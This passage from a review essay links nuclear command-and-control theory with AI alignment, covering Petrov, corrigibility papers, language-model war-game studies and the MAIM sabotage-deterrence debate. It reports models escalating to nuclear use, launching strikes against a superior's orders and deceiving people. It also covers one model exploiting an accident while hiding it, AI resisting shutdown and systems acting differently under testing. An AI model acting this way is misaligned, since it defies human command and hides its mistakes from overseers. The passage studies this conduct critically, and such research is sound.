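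Sagan also argued that backups can cause accidents. The United States kept armed bombers in the air partly as a backup for the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. They watched the radar so that commanders could tell an attack on it from a broken communications link. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed near the radar with four nuclear bombs on board. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, the accident would have looked like an attack. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

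He later applied the argument to guards at nuclear plants, who may share a weakness, rely on each other to stay alert, or lead managers to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. But Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, points out that extra guards may still help, and that these concerns are only a reason for planners to think carefully about how many they need.

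The historical record can't settle the dispute between the two theories. As the optimists would expect, no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, but the near misses show how often safeguards failed. In *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Milan quotes Sagan's view that the military had been "asked to do the impossible" and had done better than anyone should have expected. Much less is known about accidents in other countries' arsenals.

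The theories also lead to different remedies. An alignment researcher would try to correct the system's objective. Perrow's theory suggests loosening the connections between parts, for instance by taking missiles off high alert, so that people have time to understand a fault. Sagan would also want to know whether an operator who pressed the off switch would be punished for a false alarm. But a theory about organisations does little to explain why a model behaves well in tests and badly in use. A developer who uses one copy of a model to monitor another needs both kinds of analysis, because the copies may share a flaw and the extra check may make managers overconfident.

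### Petrov and the human check

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Its satellites had actually detected sunlight on clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. As Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains, he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested.

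Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though many accounts credit him with doing so. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before launching any missiles. These facts cast doubt on the Irregular Warfare Center's view that Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain". Petrov's report was still valuable, since he couldn't know what his superiors would do, and a mistaken confirmation might have led them to raise the alert level of their forces.

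Petrov could help because he used information that the computer did not. A person who only rereads the computer's output adds much less. Suppose an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being genuine, as in the earlier calculation for the warning aid. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few missiles as Petrov's computer reported, but nine in ten false alarms would show so few, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 per cent. The officers who doubted the 1960 alarm likewise considered that Khrushchev was in New York.

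Automation bias can remove this benefit even when a person formally makes the decision. In the off-switch example, a judge who approves everything the robot proposes yields −2, the same as with no judge. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) warns that an officer who simply trusted the warning system might have acted very differently from Petrov. Hammond and colleagues note that the Patriot crew in the Tornado shooting had one minute to override the system and did not.

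In one survey experiment, 113 people, most without relevant expertise, decided whether to launch a nuclear strike in five imaginary crises with North Korea. In the last crisis, the intelligence suggested little danger, but some participants saw what they believed was an AI's advice to strike first. Among those whose AI adviser had been right in the earlier crises, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an adviser and 9.1 per cent of those whose adviser had made one obvious mistake earlier. The experiment had no group with a human adviser, so part of the effect may be trust in advice of any kind. But it suggests that a machine's good record can make people too willing to follow it. Petrov had good reason to doubt his warning system because it was new, while an officer whose warning aid has been right for years may have lost the habit of checking it.

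Scepticism is also risky, because Petrov's judgement would have been an "always" failure if the attack had been real. People remember him because he was right, so we can't infer from his case how often officers should overrule their instruments.

### A lock has no aims of its own

A permissive action link, the lock on a nuclear weapon, can break or be bypassed by people, but it won't try to open itself, so its designers can concentrate on making it hard to defeat. A trained AI system may have learned to pursue a goal, and could treat an off switch as an obstacle. Soares and colleagues therefore want to remove the system's incentive to resist. They think it unwise to build one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a very capable system might find a gap that its designers missed.

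In this respect an AI system is more like an officer with delegated authority than like a lock. Both have to interpret instructions written in advance, and both may act on aims their superiors don't share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with principal-agent theory, which economists use to study how an employer can get an employee to serve the employer's interests. Feaver applied that theory to soldiers and civilian leaders in his 2003 book *Armed Servants*. The comparison is imperfect, because an officer has their own interests, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a robot is misaligned because its designers can't specify the right objective for every situation.

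A designer may even be able to use a system's goals to make it stop. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, plus a useful task to pursue while it cannot shut itself down. If it became capable enough to reach the switch, it would turn itself off. This resembles the component that fails early in a burning warhead, except that the component can fail in only a few ways. A capable AI might choose a terrible way to shut down, and Conitzer gives the example of blowing up the world.

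A weapon can also fail to stop without having any aims. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) applies the alignment field's "stop button problem" to autonomous weapons, using the example of an imaginary unit that ignores a recall because it conflicts with an order to "defend at all costs". A simple program would do the same if its designers had ranked the two commands in the wrong order. Ordinary testing could catch that mistake, but might not catch a system that behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested.

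### What the papers cite

The founding papers on corrigibility, *Corrigibility* (eight references) and *The Off-Switch Game* (thirteen), cite nothing on nuclear command and nothing by Feaver, Perrow or Sagan. They cite mainly philosophy, economics, computer science and earlier work on AI risk. Both papers are short and technical, and their theorems don't depend on the nuclear literature. That literature would have been more useful for examining their assumptions, especially that switching a system off is harmless and that someone will be ready to press the button.

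Later work on AI safety draws on some of this history. Hammond and colleagues cite David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* on Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation if the country's leaders were dead or out of action. They use the example to warn that AI systems could make commitments that nobody can reverse in time. Perimeter was also an extreme attempt to ensure that weapons would "always" work when needed, at some risk of a launch that should "never" happen.

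Papers in both fields cite *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book with chapters on AI and nuclear war. Soares and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, and Borrie cites the book when discussing what probability of nuclear use is acceptable.

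## What have language-model war games found, and who uses the results?

Since 2024, researchers have had language models act as national leaders in simulated crises and counted how often the models choose violence. These experiments are the clearest joint work between the two fields, because several of the teams pair machine-learning researchers with security scholars. They also revive the practice of replacing human players with computer models, which RAND tried in its war games in the 1950s. John Emery's 2021 history of those games found that the change led to more "rational" play and also to more use of nuclear weapons.

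### Eight nations run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes war games among eight invented nations whose histories and ambitions loosely resemble those of real countries. In each game, one language model played all eight nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Each game opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. The researchers ran each opening ten times with each of five models, for a total of 150 games.

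The researchers scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for routine business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. When the game opened without a crisis, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the jumps. Every model also built up its armed forces, although it could have disarmed.

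GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. The contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base is the most direct evidence in these experiments that this training, which alignment researchers study, affects nuclear choices. But GPT-4-Base sometimes wrote nonsense, so some of its attacks may reflect incoherence more than aggression.

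The escalation score can hide such differences, because 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. In the games that opened without a crisis, GPT-4-Base took about 17 times as many nuclear actions as GPT-3.5, yet its average score was slightly lower (19.1 against 20.9). A developer who trained a model to lower this score might get less posturing and just as many nuclear attacks, which would be a specification failure.

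On three of the models, the team also tested seven changes to the prompt, such as removing the nations' goals or saying that the game was only a simulation. None of the changes significantly affected the average score, but GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when its nations had no goals. The team ran only ten games for each version, so the test could easily have missed other effects.

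### Human experts and simulated teams

Those games had no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advises the president on how to respond and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second half, the weapon has misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Each model played 80 games for each version of the set-up, simulating a discussion among six advisers and then choosing from the same 21 actions as the experts.

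GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that there was no statistically significant difference between how often the model and the experts chose an action. If half of the expert teams chose an action, a comparison of 48 teams with 80 simulated games could easily miss a gap of 15 percentage points.

Some of the differences would matter in a real crisis. The president's briefing lists three priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the Chinese vessels more often with these priorities in the briefing than without them. This may be a defensible reading of a list that puts American lives first, but it shows that telling a model to avoid escalation may not be enough to prevent it.

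The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all six as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's actions. This is a serious flaw in a game meant for studying crises, because stability researchers often want to know how a cautious government's response would differ from a reckless one's.

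### Orders, deadlines and accidents

Later experiments put models under more pressure. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. They designed scenarios in which being helpful conflicted with being harmless and honest, then recorded whether the agent took a catastrophic action, such as a nuclear strike, and whether it deceived anyone. Agents did both without being instructed to, and stronger reasoning often increased these risks. Some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a superior's orders. An alignment researcher would call this a failure of corrigibility, and Feaver would recognise it as a failure of "never", the requirement that nuclear weapons never be used without authorisation.

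In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another, and copies of themselves, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model led a fictional superpower resembling the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn it assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and its choice did not have to match the announced intention. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

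| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a test without deadlines would have greatly understated the risk.

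Payne also included accidents. Between 5 and 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions became one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew this was unintended. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, while Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. The table counts these accidents, so some of the tactical uses may also have been accidental. A player could admit an accident publicly, but some models chose to exploit it. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to use this to secure territory. A hotline would not help much if the side that made the mistake preferred to keep it secret.

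Payne's 95 per cent is not directly comparable with the 0.2 per cent that Rivera and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, because Payne counted games and they counted actions. Their games contained hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game when there was no crisis at the start. Nuclear actions can therefore be a small share of all actions and still occur in many games.

### Asking the same question again

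The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. It used 151 scenarios written by two international relations scholars. It put real countries in the decision-maker's position and asked eight models each question five times, which produced 380,560 answers. The 76 scenarios on escalation offered five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

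The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of these answers, and almost all of those choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation (58 per cent). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but their design cannot test whether they are.

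All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. If a model gave its most common answer to every question with a probability of 84.5 per cent, all five answers would agree about 43 per cent of the time (0.845^5 ≈ 0.43), and at least four would agree about 83 per cent of the time. At least four actually agreed only 67 per cent of the time, so the models seem to answer some questions quite consistently and others much less so. The team deliberately introduced part of this variation by using a setting that makes answers vary, as Rivera and colleagues did. Even so, an officer who asked once could not tell whether asking again would produce different advice.

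Other studies that Jensen and colleagues review also found that models' answers were unstable. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, could change a model's decision. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### Imitation and incentives

Language models learn from text, so in these games they may be imitating stories about war. GPT-4-Base sometimes clearly did, as when it gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its reasoning before proposing peace talks. The other models gave more relevant reasons, but Rivera and colleagues warn that these probably don't explain the choices either. They suggest, without testing it, that models may have learned from scholarship that focuses more on how crises escalate than on how they calm down. Payne similarly suggests that Cold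 War writing on "usable" tactical weapons may have influenced the models in his games.

This objection does not much weaken a safety test, because a defence ministry that buys a model also gets whatever the model learned from novels and textbooks. It is a bigger problem for Payne's claim that his games support the theories of Schelling and Kahn. The models were probably trained on text about both men's ideas and may be reproducing them, so the games are weak evidence that real leaders would do the same.

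Payne replies that models need a recognisable setting to draw on relevant knowledge. He adds that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the models behaved very differently in the same Cold War setting. The setting therefore did not determine everything, but it could still have made all three models more warlike. His reply also suggests that the leaders' personalities had limited influence, although one leader was cautious and the other a risk-taker. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similarly limited influence with their pacifists and sociopaths.

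The rules of Payne's games also favour escalation. When two players act at once, the one that escalates further gains territory, and a player wins outright by gaining enough of it. A player that made a concession would normally lose territory, which may help explain why none did. These rules encourage the kind of victory on points that Wiener warned about.

In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing warns that the opponent may attack within hours and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." In Schelling's model, a government that believes this does better by striking. Gemini may have reasoned correctly from a briefing that left it little choice. The study did not test whether it would have questioned the intelligence, as Petrov did.

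Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because only some scenarios had deadlines and two of those also threatened the state's survival. Jensen and colleagues isolated the effect of pressure better by asking the same question with and without extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. The extra sentences raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models.

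Rivera and colleagues defend their prompts by arguing that real users would also give a model goals and a history of disputes. That argument is reasonable for a military planning aid. Xu and colleagues built their scenarios to expose dangerous behaviour, so their results show that a model can fail under severe stress, but not how often it would fail in use.

### Simulated leaders and actual uses

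No government is known to be planning to let a language model manage a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. They and Payne accept that language models should not make these decisions, but expect models to influence the analysis and options that leaders see. Rivera and colleagues add that automation bias could leave an advisory model making the decisions in practice.

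Shanahan worries that the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and language models that feed information into nuclear decisions could give leaders false confidence, and he wants governments to examine them. The false report about the Chinese ship is an example of this problem. None of the war games tests for it, because their models receive a finished briefing and choose an action. The survey experiment in which an AI adviser urged people to strike North Korea comes closer to doing so, because it measured how advice changed a human decision.

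A more immediate use for the results is in war-gaming itself. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* says AI could help staff write scenarios, run exercises faster and find new strategies. It also reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. The five studies directly test how models behave as simulated players, and the one by Lamparth and colleagues is the most useful here because it includes human experts. Its simulated advisers almost never argued, so a staff that relied on those models would have rehearsed its plans with little debate.

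The games also leave out the kind of inadvertent escalation that Posen described. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, a player can attack a nation but cannot choose a target within it, so a player cannot unknowingly bomb a coastal radar that also warns of nuclear attack. Payne's list of actions describes each step clearly enough for a player to recognise the nuclear threshold. The accidents in his game are technical failures or unauthorised acts, not deliberate orders that cross a threshold the player failed to recognise.

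### Authors, references and later use

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Max Lamparth co-wrote both 2024 studies. Lamparth's funding came from Stanford's centres for AI safety and for international security, and from its initiative on existential risk. Jensen and colleagues are three researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and four from the AI company Scale AI. Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues had named among the companies building military decision systems for the US government, has a commercial interest in how people test such models. The other two studies each come from a single field. Payne is a strategy scholar at King's College London, and Xu and colleagues are computer scientists at Tsinghua University.

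The reference lists mostly follow the authors' backgrounds. Rivera and colleagues cite Kahn, Schelling and Sagan, along with papers on training models with human feedback and on how people defeat safety training, but they don't cite Jervis or Posen. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on human feedback and war-gaming methods, but not Schelling or Jervis. Payne cites Schelling, Jervis, Kahn and Horowitz. He also suggests that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that deadlines could overcome this restraint. That is a claim about alignment, but he cites no technical alignment paper for it. Rivera and colleagues had compared models with and without such training two years earlier, but Payne cites their study only for its findings on escalation.

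Later authors in both fields have used the results mainly as a warning. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published a policy brief on the findings of Rivera and colleagues that also discusses a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Payne cites both 2024 studies but argues that earlier experiments were typically too short or simple to capture a long crisis, although Rivera's games lasted 14 turns. Jensen and colleagues cite all three studies and point to gaps in them to justify a broader test, which they hope will help oversight bodies and procurement officials.

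On the machine-learning side, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites Rivera and Xu to argue that arms control is not ready for military AI. It describes their results as similar, though Rivera's study scored the actions of eight nations and Xu's put single agents under deliberate stress. Xu and colleagues, who published at a computational linguistics conference, cite Rivera's study for a statistical practice. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), which presents software for playing war games in ordinary language, cites both 2024 studies. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) cites Xu's results as evidence that autonomous models can be dangerous and deceptive. Its two sentences on the results don't mention how much pressure the scenarios applied.

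None of these later papers tests whether retraining a model makes it escalate less. Rivera and colleagues proposed such a study in 2024, and Payne proposed one again in 2026. It would need a security scholar to decide when restraint is wise and when it invites attack, and an alignment researcher to check that the model hadn't just learned to pass the test.

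## What happened when AI safety researchers borrowed deterrence theory?

AI safety researchers have also borrowed from the study of war to think about the competition to build advanced AI. An influential 2013 model used the idea of an arms race but nothing from deterrence theory. A more ambitious attempt in 2025 proposed that great powers threaten sabotage to keep each other from building superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

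### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

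A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given the others' choices.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just over 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's level is *s*, overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.3 to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is above 0.3/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, so the race has a 70 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

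The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which *µ* is 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. Total ignorance is always safest, but knowing only your own capability can be either safer or riskier than knowing everyone's. If *µ* and *e* are both 0.5, two teams have a 67 per cent chance of disaster when they know each other's capabilities as well as their own, compared with 78 per cent when each knows only its own.

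Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, merging teams and, in some conditions, keeping capabilities secret. They concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Arms controllers usually want states to reveal more, for example by announcing exercises. Both approaches can be right, because the teams in the model can't attack each other and can respond to what they learn only by hurrying, while a government may attack because it doesn't know what its rival is doing.

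### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what happens when competitors can attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI. The three want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, keep the United States competitive, and deter any state from seeking dominance through AI. They call the deterrence part of their strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating nuclear retaliation.

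The researchers argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps by finding a way to disable their nuclear forces. A state that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everyone. They concluded that rivals would sabotage any project to build superintelligence, whichever outcome they expected, and that a state that foresaw this would not begin one.

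For this to work, governments first have to detect a dangerous project by watching each other's chips, data centres and scientists. They also need a credible threat. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of "maiming attacks" that starts with covert interference in a training run, rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and ends with threats to targets unrelated to AI. To limit the damage, states would build data centres far from cities. They would also leave ordinary AI services alone and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals lost hope of stopping them.

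Alignment researchers were already familiar with the idea of attacking data centres. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on frontier AI development and said its signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by his institute, MIRI, mentions this proposal. Yudkowsky wanted force to back a treaty, whereas MAIM in its simplest form does not need one.

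Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They present MAIM partly as a forecast of what frightened states will do anyway and partly as a set of measures to make that less dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about any race to superintelligence. This is a fair answer to critics who say only that such a race could lead to war, but it doesn't address the objection that preparing and announcing sabotage would make war more likely.

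Alignment matters little in this argument. In the 2013 model, the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. Under MAIM, a state gains little protection from being careful, because its rivals fear a superintelligence it controls as much as one nobody controls. Hendrycks and Khoja partly restore alignment's role by tying the threat to the riskiest ways of developing AI, which would give states a reason to choose safer ones.

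### Watching a rival's laboratories

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. It supports the aim of MAIM but questions whether the United States and China can observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count but may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

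Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying could raise tensions, because an agent checking whether a rival is close to superintelligence looks much like one stealing secrets to reach it first. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its programme look backward.

A simple calculation shows how dangerous poor information could be. Suppose a state would lose 100 points if its rival completed a superintelligence, and would lose 10 points by attempting sabotage, which works half the time. Sabotage is then worthwhile when the chance that the rival is about to succeed exceeds 10/50, or 20 per cent. If the loss from a rival's success is 1,000 points, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, and a state acting at that threshold would be wrong 49 times out of 50. MAIM relies on high stakes to make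 the threat of sabotage believable, but higher stakes also reduce the evidence a state needs before acting, which makes mistaken sabotage more likely.

AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each state anticipates the other's reasoning. One state expects its rival to see it as close to superintelligence and attack for that reason, so it attacks first. This closely resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

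Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say it would do so in any race. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls the original version of this argument circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something that it needs inspections to see. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, but its rival would have reason to resist such blackmail. In Hendrycks and Khoja's later essay, states start with ordinary espionage and supplement it with inspections, which avoids the circularity only if the espionage is good enough to begin with.

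### Drawing a red line

Hendrycks's preferred red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this leaves rivals too little time. The share of research that AI does will probably rise gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model that gets better at ordinary programming will often get better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it, in ways they don't fully foresee.

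MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the rule would also hold back useful AI, a delay MIRI accepts. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that better algorithms may reduce the need for hardware. If so, a state could respect a limit on chips and still build what the limit was meant to prevent, which alignment researchers would recognise as specification gaming.

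Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also say that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly what they mean. Similarly, laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people.

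These examples are only partly convincing. No state has taken down the American power grid, but we can't tell whether fear of retaliation is the reason. Courts gradually settle what "reasonable" means, but no court could do this for the United States and China. Still, states have often left some doubt about when they would fight, as the United States does over Taiwan, so vagueness alone does not make MAIM unworkable.

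Hendrycks and Khoja add that, if talks fail, a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who was responsible. It is hard for the same attack to go unattributed and still serve as a warning. Engineers who find a corrupted training run may blame a software fault, in which case the sabotage delays the project without warning the rival.

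### Whether the threat would deter

RAND published the first major reply from deterrence scholars on 13 March 2025, about a week after the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted both that states could carry out the threat and that it would stop anyone. Mazarr later summarised their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that finished its superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack.

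Rehman and colleagues argued that even a believable threat might not deter a state, because a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 points, giving up is worth 0, and the project takes 5 points of effort. If rivals have a chance *q* of stopping the project, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 5, which is better than giving up as long as *q* is below 95 per cent.

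Deterrence theorists call this denial, because the threat is only that the project will fail. Under the alternative, punishment, rivals who stopped the project would also do damage elsewhere. If that damage came to 100 points, *q* would need to be only 47.5 per cent. The upper rungs of the ladder matter for this reason, but they are also the most likely to start a war. If the state expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway, giving up is worth less than 0, so the threat has to be even stronger.

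MIRI doubts that sabotage could come near 95 per cent. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to a saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the exercises MIRI describes, where players acted out an AI race between the United States and China, sabotage slowed both sides but had not yet stopped either one. The sample of games was small, and players invented their own estimates of what sabotage could do.

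Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. Advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground, the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. They also set a lower standard for success, counting the threat of sabotage as useful if it makes a rival spend money on protection, choose less dangerous methods or reveal its intentions, even though the project continues. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it makes the comparison with MAD much weaker, because MAD is supposed to prevent nuclear attacks, not delay them.

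China's beliefs are a separate uncertainty. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the first premise of MAIM about a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that Chinese officials may not take predictions of total dominance seriously. If the next premise, that China would then resort to sabotage, were equally likely, the chance of both holding would be only about half. The institute also doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power completely. Dozens of warheads might survive, which would be enough to make an attacker hesitate.

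### Preventive war and the missing second strike

Security scholars distinguish pre-emption, striking an enemy who is about to attack, from prevention, striking now because a rival may become too strong later. States can defend pre-emption as self-defence much more easily than prevention. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "preventive sabotage", but Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emption. They argue that a bid for total dominance through AI could count as an act of war, so stopping it would be self-defence. The RAND group had called the threat "unilateral and coercive".

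In the usual vocabulary, a cyberattack on an unfinished AI system is preventive, even if it falls well short of war, because it is meant to stop a shift in power that hasn't happened yet. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The purpose is similar, but the risks are different because China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The American debate over stopping China's nuclear programme, recounted in a history that *Superintelligence Strategy* cites, is a more awkward precedent. Officials decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so states do sometimes accept a rival's new weapon. But a few bombs could not have given China world dominance, and the case therefore doesn't show what a government would do if it believed superintelligence could give a rival that dominance.

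MAD differs from MAIM in a more basic way. According to Mazarr, MAD kept the peace because both sides had a secure second strike and neither could gain by attacking first. He writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD because it makes the first strike the means of keeping order. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAD relies on retaliation and MAIM on pre-emption, but they call the comparison a teaching aid and object to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. In one such critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks several things that made MAD work, including clear red lines, visibility, attribution and reliable retaliation.

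Dropping the comparison creates a problem, because second-strike forces also let governments wait rather than strike first. Ellsberg objected to unprotected missiles in Europe because they invited attack, and MAIM would similarly require states to keep their most valuable AI projects exposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also kept each side vulnerable, but it left each free to protect its submarines. Under MAIM, any remaining stability during an exchange of sabotage would come mostly from the two countries' nuclear forces, which superintelligence is supposed to threaten.

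Leaving projects exposed also creates a security dilemma. A laboratory might strengthen its defences to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, which most safety researchers would welcome, but a rival could see the same defences as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state that hardens its projects while refusing talks and ignoring earlier warnings would confirm its "belligerent intentions". Jervis's account of the British and German navies suggests more caution about inferring intentions from protective measures.

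### Resilience, or not racing

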